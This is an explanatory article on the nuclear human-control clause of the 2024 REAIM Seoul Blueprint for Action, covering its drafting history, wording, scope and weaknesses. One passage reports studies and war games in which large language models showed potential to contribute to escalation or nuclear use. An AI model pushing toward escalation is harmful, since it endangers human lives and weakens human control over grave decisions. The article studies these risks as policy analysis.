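# The Nuclear Human-Control Paragraph of the 2024 REAIM Seoul Blueprint for Action

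## The REAIM summits and nuclear command and control

In September 2024, at a summit in Seoul on the military use of artificial intelligence (AI), South Korea issued a non-binding document, the Blueprint for Action. In its fifth paragraph, the 61 supporting states stress that it is "especially crucial" to keep humans in control of, and involved in, every action critical to a decision on using nuclear weapons. China sent a delegation but did not support the document. The outcome document of the next summit in the series, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, did not mention nuclear weapons. The Seoul paragraph is the only passage on nuclear weapons in the three summits' texts.

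### How REAIM works

REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (RSIS, Singapore, 2026) describes it as an initiative of middle powers. The founders wanted a forum with a broader scope than the long-running diplomatic talks on lethal autonomous weapons. In its call for session proposals for the first summit, the Government of the Netherlands (2022) left those weapons to other forums and announced a "next step" on military AI in general.

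The summits bring together officials and people from companies, universities and campaign groups. Asia Business Daily counted 1,952 delegates from 96 countries at the Seoul meeting and described the format as "1.5-track", a diplomatic term for a meeting that is only half official. Most of the programme was discussion, with three plenary panels, 47 breakout sessions and an exhibition by Korean firms, according to *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Governments met separately on the second day in a ministerial roundtable of over 90 states, and the closing session that followed adopted the Blueprint. South Korea hosted the summit with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons.

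The host of each summit drafts its outcome document. Between February and June 2024, the Dutch and South Korean governments and their regional partners held five consultations, in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi, Santiago and online, which South Korea then used in drafting the Blueprint. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, attended all five. In *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance*, Afina (2024) found six matters on which the regions converged, including compliance with international law, the human element and help for states with less expertise. Nuclear weapons are not one of the six, which suggests that the nuclear clause came from outside the consultations.

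*The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026), a report on a second round of consultations, records that a few governments commented on the draft Blueprint in online meetings beforehand, while a few others first saw the text at the summit. A government that wants to endorse the document also needs approval from its own ministries. That can take several layers of clearance, and some governments had no ministry in charge of military AI.

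At the end of a REAIM summit, the host announces a document rather than a treaty, invites states to endorse it and publishes a list of those that do. The list can grow after the summit. RSIS counted 40 endorsers of the A Coruña text in late February 2026, and the running list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45. Each state decides only for itself, so China's absence from the Seoul list did not hold up the Blueprint, whereas one objection can hold up a text in a forum that works by consensus.

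### What an endorsement is worth

A state that endorses REAIM's Blueprint for Action (2024) publicly supports it but takes on no legal duty. It need not change its procedures, report on its weapons or open them to inspection, and the Blueprint creates no body to request these steps. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, raised this difficulty in remarks to Reuters in Seoul: "How do we deal with the fact that not everyone is complying?" (Lee, *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*).

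Endorsements can also have effects that are slower and harder to measure. Commentators at RSIS (2025) argued that a binding agreement on military AI may not come soon, if at all, so much may depend on whether meetings like REAIM can entrench norms that deter bad behaviour. There is some evidence of an effect on policy: officials told the 2025 consultations that the first two REAIM documents had fed into their national strategies, and that REAIM's work had informed states' legal reviews of new weapons. African governments in particular had written or begun a good number of strategies in 2024 and 2025. This evidence is soft, though, because officials were describing their own governments' progress at meetings convened by the summits' organisers. None of the effects Afina lists concerns nuclear forces.

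A state's absence from the list of endorsers is also hard to interpret. Many states that did not endorse the Blueprint kept attending the consultations, and Afina concludes that not endorsing it did not necessarily mean unwillingness to take part. Some states disagreed with the substance. Others had no national policy on military AI yet and did not want to endorse an international one first, or had internal disputes after the organisers invited two ministries separately. A significant number, from several regions, preferred to keep formal talks between states inside the United Nations.

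### The Hague summit of 2023

About 2,000 delegates attended the first summit, held in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. It ended with the Call to Action, which the Government of the Netherlands (2023) presented as a way to move responsible military AI up the political agenda. The Dutch government also announced a Global Commission, a panel of experts to clarify what military AI is and set out the conditions for governing it well. The commission reported in September 2025.

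The 2023 REAIM Call to Action has 25 short paragraphs. In the first sixteen, the supporters state shared views, including that nobody can fully foresee the effects of military AI, that data need protection, and that soldiers should understand the systems they use. One of these paragraphs weighs the military disadvantage of adopting AI too late against the accidental harm of adopting it too early. The remaining nine mostly invite states to write national strategies, researchers to study the problems, and companies to share good practice.

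The text does not mention nuclear weapons or even use the word "weapon". The closest passages are a reference in the preamble to "the risk of unintended escalation within the spectrum of armed force" and two general paragraphs on people. One commits the supporters to ensuring that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions when they use AI, and the other calls for human oversight that allows for people's limited time and capacity. These passages do not exclude nuclear forces, but a government could endorse them without taking a position on nuclear weapons, which made them easy to accept.

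Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence* described the call as "modest" and reported objections from human rights experts and academics that it was not binding and did not address concerns such as AI-guided drones. The United States used the summit to propose its own framework, while China recommended working through the United Nations.

Both endorsed the call anyway. The Dutch government's official list has 57 countries and territories. Wopke Hoekstra, the Dutch foreign minister, spoke of more than 60 in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event* (2023). The lower figure is safer because the list includes names, and Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* gave the same figure a month later.

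The United States, China, France and the United Kingdom endorsed the 2023 Call to Action. The other five nuclear-armed states, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, did not. According to the technology news site TechSpot, the organisers did not invite Russia, whereas Israel attended and chose not to sign. China endorsed the Call to Action, which has no nuclear language, but not the 2024 Blueprint, which does. This difference alone does not establish why China withheld its endorsement in 2024, because the Blueprint also differs from the Call to Action in many other ways.

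### From warning to launch

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state detects a nuclear attack, decides what to do and sends the order. Governments keep much of it secret and do not all define it the same way. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), notes that in China the term refers mainly to the software of technical command systems, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for planning, decision-making and managing the forces. The systems share the purpose of warning leaders in time and putting their nuclear plans into effect.

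A simplified chain of five steps is enough for reading the Seoul paragraph: detect, assess, present options, decide, and transmit and execute. The United States divides the work into five functions that do not match these steps one for one. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, by the retired Air Force general Shanahan, explains that the American function of "decision-making" covers assessment, review and consultation on nuclear use. An American officer who promises human control of nuclear "decision-making" may therefore be promising more than a layman would assume.

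The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) says that nuclear operations have used automation and AI for decades, and treats modern machine learning as the next addition.

Satellites, radars and intelligence services gather the data used to detect an attack. Machine learning could sort this data faster and flag an attack earlier, which might give leaders more time to respond. It could also raise false alarms. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated warning system, Oko, malfunctioned and reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false.

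Somebody then has to assess whether a warning is real, where the attack comes from and how large it is. AI could combine many streams of data into a single estimate. Su and colleagues warn that the world has had too few nuclear crises to train such a system on, and that its users may be unable to tell how it reached its answer. An enemy might also have corrupted the data long before the crisis, a concern raised in the 2025 REAIM consultations.

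Next, staff put options before the leader. Software could match weapons to targets, revise a plan as the other side's forces move, or recommend a response. Su and colleagues cite several studies and war games in which large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, showed the potential to contribute to escalation or even nuclear use. A leader who chooses freely among options that software drew up is in control, but not fully.

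AI is least welcome in the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, included automated retaliatory launch, in which a machine would fire back without waiting for a person, among the possible applications of AI. In The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, US Air Force and Space Force officers rule this out, insisting that a machine alone will never be in a position to decide on nuclear use.

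Last, the order has to reach the submarine, missile silo and aircraft crews who carry it out. The same officers hope that AI will help orders arrive quickly and securely. NTI also considered autonomous nuclear-weapon systems, which might carry out the order without a crew.

Saltini (2023), in *AI and Nuclear Command, Control and Communications*, compared the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. All five stress human oversight of nuclear decisions, though it is unclear how far they agree on what it means. All five also see value in AI for situational awareness, early detection of threats and decision support. Those uses belong to the first three steps, before a leader makes a decision, so a promise confined to the fourth step would leave most of the AI these governments want unrestricted.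 The Seoul paragraph is broader, at least on its face, because it covers actions that inform a nuclear decision as well as those that execute it. Three of the five were already using wording that broad before South Korea began drafting.

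## Where the wording came from, 2022 to 2023

The core of the Seoul paragraph, nineteen consecutive words from "maintain" to "employment", had already appeared in a paper that the United States, the United Kingdom and France submitted to a treaty conference in 2022. The US State Department used the same nineteen words in a declaration on military AI in February 2023, but left them out of the revised declaration it published that November.

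### The three-power formula

Calls for a public promise about AI and nuclear weapons are slightly older than this wording. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". In June 2022 the British government promised to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons however it used AI, and encouraged other nuclear powers to do the same. The Arms Control Association, an American non-profit, collects these statements in *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Both statements concern authority over the weapons, and neither expressly covers the warnings and analysis that reach a leader before a decision to use them.

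France, the United Kingdom and the United States set out the three-power formula in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a working paper dated 29 July 2022 that they wrote for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They pledged to "maintain human control and involvement" in every action critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. They described this as "long-standing policy", so by their own account they were recording existing practice rather than accepting a new limit.

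The working paper does not mention AI. The pledge is the seventh of nine items on reducing the risk of nuclear war. In two others, the three governments commit to giving leaders enough time to think in a crisis and to keeping the weapons under control to prevent accidents and unauthorised detonations. A reader in 2022 could have taken the pledge as another safeguard against haste and error, whatever technology was involved.

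The three powers offered the nine items as examples of what the whole conference might endorse, so they were looking for wider support two years before Seoul. They needed Russia's agreement, but in the same paper they condemned its invasion of Ukraine and its "reckless nuclear actions". The conference ended without a consensus document, as did the ones before and after it, according to Kimball (2026) in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*.

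The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the Biden administration's statement of its nuclear strategy and forces, used wording close to the formula. The Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for the actions critical to informing and executing the President's decisions to start and to stop using nuclear weapons. The promise closes a paragraph on unintended escalation, which also says that American land-based missiles are not on "hair trigger" alert, that several layers of control guard against a mistaken or unauthorised launch, and that the country does not rely on firing while under attack. This passage does not mention AI either.

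The working paper came out before the Review and is dated three months earlier. The Pentagon released the Review on 27 October 2022, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (2022), which helped to write it. American officials may still have drafted the Review's sentence first, since such reviews take a long time to prepare. The two sentences are too similar for coincidence, but the dates do not show which was adapted from the other.

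### The formula enters a text on AI

On 16 February 2023, the second day of the first REAIM summit, American officials in The Hague unveiled a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which was separate from the summit's Call to Action. The Declaration was a non-binding list of good practices for armed forces, such as testing, auditing and senior oversight. One item recast the three-power formula as advice to all states. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* treated it as a "cardinal proposal" of the document, while DefenseScoop, a military technology news site, listed it among "about a dozen" best practices.

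The table sets the four versions side by side.

| Part of the sentence | Working paper, July 2022 | Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Political Declaration, February 2023 | Seoul Blueprint, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who undertakes it | "we will maintain" | "the United States will maintain" | "States should maintain" | "it is especially crucial to maintain" |
| The human role | "human control and involvement" | "a human 'in the loop'" | "human control and involvement" | "human control and involvement" |
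| Which actions | "for all actions critical to informing and executing" | "for all actions critical to informing and executing" | "for all actions critical to informing and executing" | "for all actions critical to informing and executing" |
| Whose decisions | "sovereign decisions" | "decisions by the President" | "sovereign decisions" | "sovereign decisions" |
| Decisions about what | "concerning nuclear weapons employment" | "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment" | "concerning nuclear weapons employment" | "concerning nuclear weapons employment" |

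From "maintain" onwards, the clauses in the Declaration and the Blueprint are identical to the one in the working paper. The Nuclear Posture Review shares only the middle of the sentence with them, though commentators often trace the wording to it. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp 2024), for instance, calls the Declaration's clause similar to the Review's.

The difference in wording between the Review and the other three texts affects how widely governments can adopt the promise. "In the loop" is a term from the debate on autonomous weapons. Under the 2012 American definition, which the Arms Control Association quotes, a human is in the loop if the weapon cannot engage a target until an operator has selected and authorised it, and "on the loop" if the operator can only step in to stop the weapon. "Control and involvement" has no such agreed definition. Su and colleagues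 point out that one government may equate human control with being in the loop and another with being on it. That ambiguity makes the phrase easier for many governments to accept but harder to check.

"The President" in an American strategy document can only mean the American president, and Britain has no president. "Sovereign decisions" suits any nuclear-armed state, but it also adds a claim absent from the Review's wording, that each state decides for itself whether to use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's "initiate and terminate" explicitly includes the order to stop, which the other versions cover only through the looser word "concerning".

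The opening words changed most. In 2022, three governments made a promise about their own forces. In February 2023, the State Department turned it into a recommendation to every state, including the great majority with no nuclear weapons. The 2024 Blueprint calls the same conduct "especially crucial" without saying who must carry it out.

Both wordings stayed in use. The Trump administration returned to a human "in the loop" and "the President's decisions" in its national report for the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In a 2025 resolution, the UN General Assembly quoted the three-power formula as French and British policy.

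### The Declaration loses its clause

When the State Department first issued the Declaration, no other country publicly joined it. Over the following months, American diplomats negotiated changes with governments that might join. Most of the changes were small. For example, "deliberate steps" against bias in AI systems became "proactive steps", and the new text included a warning about automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's output too readily. Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, counts twelve principles in the February version and ten in the revised one. The revised version, which Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 with 31 endorsing states, no longer included the nuclear clause.

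Depp, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, says the clause was left out because many of the signatories believed that agreeing to constrain nuclear weapons would help to legitimise them, and did not want to do so. This is plausible, since a government that rejects nuclear weapons altogether could well object to a sentence that treats their use as a sovereign decision. But Depp does not identify the governments or cite a source, and American officials do not seem to have confirmed the account in public. Two weeks after the announcement, Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser who helped to develop the Declaration, published a paragraph-by-paragraph commentary with Jenks, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). It explains the choice of individual words such as "unintended" and "minimize",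 but does not mention the missing clause.

The revised Declaration still applies to all military AI, including nuclear systems. The principle closest to the dropped clause is that states should have senior officials oversee "high-consequence applications". But Steene and Jenks note that this principle covers a system's development and deployment, not its use. It would therefore apply when a government installs AI in a warning network, but not when a leader acts on the warning.

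In practice, dropping the pledge from the revised text did not release any nuclear power from a commitment. The United States, the United Kingdom and France endorsed it, and all three had already made the pledge individually. China did not endorse the text, and according to Depp in March 2024, India, Pakistan and Israel had not either. But the change removed the support of dozens of states without nuclear weapons for a norm about states that have them, and some of the pressure they might have put on Russia and China.

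### The search for another forum

Kahn and Depp both wanted the United States to take the clause elsewhere, starting with the nuclear powers, but neither proposed REAIM. Kahn proposed a separate commitment among the nuclear powers and thought it "could be an easy win", since three of them already followed the principle. Depp favoured the regular meetings of the P5, the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Depp suggested that if China and Russia refused, the other three could ask the treaty's wider membership to support the 2022 pledge.

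In *Remarks at NPT PrepCom Side Event on Technological Complexity and Nuclear Reduction*, a State Department official speaking at a preparatory meeting for the treaty's next review conference quoted the 2022 pledge and called it a "clear red line" for the use of new technology. The three powers had not mentioned AI when they published the pledge, but by then Washington was treating it as a rule about AI and similar technologies.

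Four months before the Seoul summit, Paul Dean, a senior arms control official at the State Department, took questions from journalists in Asia. In the transcript, the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024), one journalist asked about human decision-making in general. Dean brought up nuclear weapons unprompted, recalled the public commitment the United States had made with Britain and France, and said that the United States "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation". The Japan Times (2024) reported this as the news from the briefing. Dean spoke of such a statement "in a P5 context" and did not connect it with the coming summit.

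Dean also described the commitment more narrowly than the three governments had written it. Dean said that only a human being would make the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that the United States would never leave that decision to AI. This description omitted the actions that inform and execute the decision, which make up most of what the written commitment covers.

### How the clause reached the Blueprint

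The wording reappeared in a wider forum, at Seoul on 10 September 2024, ten months after it was dropped from the American-led Declaration. By Dean's count, 54 states had endorsed the Declaration as of May 2024, not including China. More than 90 states, including China, attended the Seoul summit.

It is unclear who proposed the clause for the Blueprint. No draft showing when it was added seems to be public, and neither South Korean nor British officials appear to have said whose idea it was. In a statement from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Foreign Minister Cho Tae-yul called the whole document a "collective achievement". Going by Afina's account, the regional consultations were probably not the source.

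Dawn's *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in military* (2024) reports that South Korean officials told reporters on the day of the Blueprint's release that it covered much of the same ground as principles laid out elsewhere, such as the American Declaration. This is the closest thing to a statement about the drafting, and it suggests the drafters had the Declaration in view. It does not explain the nuclear clause, because the Declaration in force by then no longer had one. The nuclear wording must have come from the February 2023 version or the three-power paper, either directly or through a later document that quoted one of them.

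The United States is an obvious candidate. Its officials had already put the formula into one text on military AI and were still promoting it in 2024. It also had close contacts with the host, as Dean had singled out South Korea and Singapore as "key, key partners" in work on the Declaration. The United Kingdom had a more direct route, because it had helped write the formula and also co-hosted the summit. It had been urging other nuclear powers to make such commitments since June 2022. South Korea could also have taken the sentence from the public record without being asked.

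Four of the five governments that hosted the Seoul summit knew the American text well. South Korea, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom were among the 45 states that had joined the revised Declaration by mid-November 2023, as Wang reported in the South China Morning Post. The revised version no longer contained the nuclear clause, but within a year these governments were presenting a text on military AI that did.

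## What the Seoul paragraph says and leaves open

Paragraph 5 of the Blueprint, as REAIM issued it, is about weapons of mass destruction in general. The supporters first stress the need to keep AI from helping states or terrorist groups acquire such weapons, then emphasise that AI should support disarmament and arms control. The nuclear clause on human control comes last, after a semicolon.

The nuclear clause fits awkwardly into the sentence. The two earlier points follow "stress" and "emphasize", which describe what the supporters are doing, but the nuclear clause begins with "and it is". The drafters took most of the clause from the earlier texts, which may be why it fits badly. Whichever verb governs the clause, the supporters are drawing attention to a point rather than promising to act on it.

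### Weak verbs and no named actor

The Blueprint opens with the words "invite all stakeholders", including companies and universities, and each numbered paragraph completes that line by asking them to affirm, recognise or stress something. The word "commit" appears only in paragraphs 10, 16 and 20, not in the nuclear paragraph. In those three, supporters commit to discussing measures for responsible military AI, helping countries with less expertise, and continuing the dialogue. Because the Blueprint is non-binding, "commit" creates no legal duty, but it carries more political weight than "stress".

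The clause does not specify who should maintain human control, and only four of the 61 supporting states have nuclear weapons of their own. For most supporters, it therefore mainly expresses a view on how other governments should run their nuclear forces.

Paragraph 5 is also easy to overlook because of its position. It is in the Blueprint's first part, on international peace and security, while the practical principles are in the second, on implementing responsible AI. Paragraph 4 lists five high-impact uses of AI that may deserve "particular policy attention", including cyber operations and decision support in combat, but nuclear command and control is not among them.

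### Control and involvement

The word "maintain" implies that humans are in control today. The paragraph sets no baseline for that control, so a government that had already automated part of its warning system could claim to be maintaining whatever human role remained.

The Seoul paragraph does not settle what "control and involvement" means, and in July 2026 the Arms Control Association still found no agreed constraints or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations. In ordinary use, control means the power to determine or change what happens, while involvement means only taking part. Because the clause requires both, a person's presence alone should not satisfy it, but how much more a government must do remains open.

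The Blueprint does not list what human control of nuclear forces might require. Diplomats have produced such a list for lethal autonomous weapons, in talks that have debated human control since 2014. According to Su and colleagues' summary of a 2024 UN report on those talks, states considered that operators need enough information about the weapon and its surroundings to comply with the law, and should be able to exercise judgement, restrict the weapon's tasks and targets, change its mission and switch it off.

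Governments disagree about the word "control". In the same talks, Britain said that human involvement would vary with the weapon and the context. Russia opposes putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because the term has no clear definition in international law. The United States largely avoids "control" and speaks of ensuring that machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. This makes the nuclear clause more notable, because the United States accepts a word for nuclear weapons that it resists for conventional ones.

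The timing of human control also matters. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025), a paper on human oversight, distinguishes design decisions before a system runs, operational decisions while it runs, and review afterwards, which is of little use after a nuclear launch. A government might argue that its generals control an automated system because they approved its design. The word "involvement" weakens that argument, because the clause calls for involvement in the actions themselves, and someone who approved the software years earlier is hardly involved when it issues a warning.

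### Which actions the clause covers

The word "critical" limits the phrase "all actions", but Su and colleagues note that states have not fully specified which actions are critical. On a narrow reading, an action is critical only if the decision could not go ahead without it. On a wide reading, it is critical if a mistake in it could change the decision. Suppose software translates an intercepted conversation between enemy officers. The narrow reading would not cover the translation, because a leader could decide without it. The wide reading would, because a bad translation might persuade the leader that an attack was coming.

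"Informing and executing" extends the clause to what happens before and after the decision. "Executing" covers sending the order and carrying it out. "Informing" covers telling a leader what is happening, which includes reading satellite data and judging whether a warning is real. This is the hardest part of the clause to satisfy, because governments want AI mostly for this work.

The list omits the act of deciding. Taken literally, the clause requires human control of the actions that inform a decision and those that execute it, and leaves the decision itself to the state. The drafters presumably thought it too obvious to mention that a person would decide, since human control of the steps before and after would make little sense if a machine made the decision. Two months later, the American and Chinese presidents affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" but did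 not mention the steps around it.

The word "sovereign" leaves the decision to each nuclear-armed state, so the clause gives other governments no say in it. That includes allies that rely on another country's nuclear weapons for protection and might expect to be consulted.

The closing reference to "nuclear weapons employment" leaves out much of the danger that AI could add to a nuclear crisis. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, warn that AI in conventional forces could help track an enemy's mobile nuclear launchers and guide non-nuclear missiles to them. A government that feared losing its nuclear weapons this way might be tempted to use them first. In December 2023, Australia, Britain and the United States tested AI on sonar data as a way to track Chinese submarines. Such a test involves no decision to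 use nuclear weapons, so it falls outside the clause even if it affects how safe another country believes its nuclear forces are.

### The goal of a world without nuclear weapons

The clause ends "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". In diplomatic usage, "without prejudice to" means that one statement does not weaken or settle another. Governments that reject nuclear weapons can therefore support human control over their use without conceding that anyone may use them. The three-power formula lacked this qualification.

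The Seoul paragraph partly addresses an objection that Depp reported about the earlier American text, that such a clause helps to legitimise nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues reported in October 2025 that officials from states without nuclear weapons had raised the same concern in closed meetings. American officials gave a milder explanation in public in November 2023, saying that consultations with allies had shown the subject needed "much more discussion".

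The added words offer little reassurance, because "ultimate" sets no date and the supporters take on no duty to disarm. A government that considers any use of nuclear weapons unlawful may still dislike a sentence about how to properly carry out a decision to use them. But it can cite the added words if critics at home ask why it supported the text.

### A stricter standard than for other weapons

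Paragraph 9(e) covers the human role in military AI generally. It calls for continued "appropriate human involvement" in the development, deployment and use of AI, with "appropriate measures" on human judgement and control over the use of force. The word "appropriate" lets each armed force decide how much involvement a given weapon needs. A missile defence system that must react in seconds might need less involvement than a drone that loiters for hours.

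The nuclear clause requires human control and involvement for every critical action, without the qualifier "appropriate", so a government has less room to argue that a short deadline justifies a smaller human role. The Pentagon makes a similar distinction in its policies. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" for autonomous weapons in general, but promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions "in all cases".

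Using nuclear weapons is a use of force, so both the nuclear paragraph and paragraph 9(e) apply to it. Paragraph 9(e) is wider in one respect, because it covers development as well as use. A company building AI for a missile warning network would fall under 9(e) before any officer relied on its product. Under paragraph 9(c), responsibility "can never be transferred to machines", which rules out blaming the software afterwards.

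### How a news agency shortened the clause

Many readers first saw the wording in shortened form. AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024) quoted the Blueprint as calling for human control and involvement "for all actions... concerning nuclear weapons employment". The ellipsis replaces the words "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions".

The agency marked the cut, but the shortened sentence has a different scope. Without "critical", it appears to cover everything connected with nuclear use, including a program that schedules submarine repairs or plans a training exercise. The cut also removes "sovereign" and "informing". "Informing" is the only word that shows the clause also covers the earlier work of warning and analysis.

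AFP opens by reporting an agreement that humans should make "the key decisions" on using nuclear weapons. This omits the actions before and after a decision, so it makes the clause seem narrower than it is, while the quotation makes it seem broader.

A South Korean report on the Blueprint kept more of the limits. Asia Business Daily's *AI Military Use, Nuclear Use Decisions Must Be Controlled by Humans* (2024) included "essential actions", "sovereign decisions" and the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons. But its English version also leaves out "informing" and refers instead to the "provision and execution" of decisions, probably because of the translation.

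### From detection to launch

The table applies the clause to the five steps of the command chain. Its sorting of the steps is an interpretation, since no government has published its own sorting.

| Step | Plainly allowed | Unclear | Plainly excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | AI flags unusual signals for a crew that can inspect the original data | AI discards signals as harmless before anyone sees them | A detector triggers a launch by itself |
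| Assess | AI offers an estimate that analysts compare with their own | AI merges many sources into one estimate that analysts cannot take apart | AI declares an attack under way and no person can question it |
| Present options | Software calculates flight times for human planners | AI ranks the options or recommends one | AI selects targets and passes them on for attack without human review |
| Decide | A leader reads AI-assisted analysis and remains free to reject it | A leader approves in advance an automatic response to certain events | A machine chooses to use nuclear weapons |
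| Transmit and execute | AI finds a working radio link for an order that a person has given | A crewless vehicle carries a nuclear weapon for days after a human order | A machine creates a launch order or fires without one |

The unclear cases at the start of the chain involve information that no person sees. A network of satellites and radars collects far more data than its operators can read, so some of it must be filtered out. Discarding a signal may be critical to informing a decision, since a filter that discards signs of a real attack leaves the leader unaware of it. Operators could check samples of the discarded data, or set the filtering rules and test them regularly. It is unclear whether either would count as "involvement" because the term has no agreed definition.

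Recommendations are harder still to judge. A leader with ten minutes and a list of three options may never ask about a fourth. If software drew up the list, it has shaped the decision, even though a person made the choice. Kimball describes commanders receiving a "menu" of countermoves devised by algorithms after an attack. A planner who can review and change the menu probably satisfies the clause, but one who merely forwards it has hardly any role beyond passing it on.

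The question of timing arises again if a leader approves a launch in advance, for example by ordering in peacetime that missiles fire if sensors detect nuclear explosions and the capital stops responding. A person would have made the decision, but nobody would control the assessment or the launch when the time came. The clause is better read as excluding this arrangement, because it requires human control for the actions that execute a decision. A government that wanted such a system could reply that a human made the decision in peacetime.

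The clause cannot require continuous human control until a weapon explodes. Nobody steers an ordinary ballistic missile after launch, and critics of the "in the loop" label argue that constant human control of any weapon up to impact is close to impossible. But the lack of control is more serious when a weapon has a long journey. Russia is reportedly developing Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-armed underwater vehicle. The clause does not make clear whether a person who ordered its launch must also be able to recall it.

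Some uses fall outside the chain. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, identifies predictive maintenance, in which software estimates when a part will fail, as one area where AI could make nuclear forces more efficient. The clause does not cover this, at least when the part is not about to affect a warning or a launch. The article also describes opportunities in planning, but some planning is surely critical to informing the decision, because war plans drawn up before a crisis become the options a leader sees during one.

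### An illustrative false alarm

Human control may be weaker than it looks, even with a person at every step. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose a warning system examines ten million events, such as rocket tests, sensor faults and odd reflections of sunlight. One event in 100,000 is a real attack. The system raises an alarm for 99% of real attacks and 0.1% of harmless events. Most people would call this system very accurate.

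Among the ten million events there are 100 real attacks, and the system catches 99 of them. The other 9,999,900 events are harmless, and 0.1% of them is about 10,000 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore:

99 ÷ (99 + 10,000) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1%

Because attacks are rare and harmless events are very common, a small error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. An officer who knows only that the system "catches 99% of attacks" could easily conclude that an alarm is 99% likely to be real, when the true likelihood is about a hundred times lower.

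Now suppose that the officer must approve each alarm before it goes to the leader, but has only the alarm itself to go on. Approving every alarm means passing on about a hundred false ones for every real one. Rejecting every alarm means being right 99% of the time, but it makes the system useless. In both cases the officer has formal authority, and an inspector who looked at the organisation chart would find a human in control, but the officer has no way to tell a real alarm from a false one.

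Even if better software cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to 0.001%, an alarm would be real only about half the time. A second source of evidence would help more. If a separate system with the original error rates also raised an alarm, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, the chance of a real attack would rise from 1% to about 91%, leaving roughly one chance in eleven of responding to an attack that never happened. If both systems had learned from the same data, or an enemy had corrupted a feed they shared, they might make the same mistake, and the second alarm would add much less evidence.

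Checking also takes time. During the May 2025 fighting with Pakistan, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at a Pakistani air base near the country's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues recount that an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Few people could question a computer's assessment in that time, whatever their formal authority.

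The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) proposes minimum conditions for real control. Decision-makers must know when an assessment comes from AI and be able to challenge its assumptions and stated confidence. They must also have the authority and the time to disregard it. The officer in the example meets only the authority condition.

The Blueprint comes closest to these conditions in paragraph 9(f), under which personnel should be able to "understand, explain, trace and trust" what AI produces. The first three would help the officer, but trust is less clearly useful when nearly all of the system's alarms are false. Automation bias already inclines people to accept a system's output, and in this example the officer mostly needs good grounds for doubting it.

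### Criticisms and replies

Many critics find the wording too vague to guide anyone. Jovana Davidovic, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), argues more generally that most policy proposals on military AI call for "meaningful human control" or "appropriate human judgment" without clarifying what the human is for, what kind of involvement is needed and what it should be directed at. The nuclear clause does better than most on the last point, since it singles out actions that inform and execute a decision, but it gives no purpose for the human role. A person might be there to catch technical errors, to weigh the moral choice or to take responsibility, and each job requires different training and information.

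Defenders can reply that the vague wording let states agree on a minimum. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan regard REAIM as a more inclusive platform for the wording than the three-power paper. Manoj Harjani's *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (RSIS, 2025) treats the nuclear point as a sign of growing consensus and as one of three places in the Blueprint where norms could develop further. The supporters do clearly agree that a machine should not decide on or launch a nuclear attack by itself, but this agreement required little concession, since no nuclear-armed supporter has publicly asked for the right to let a machine do so.

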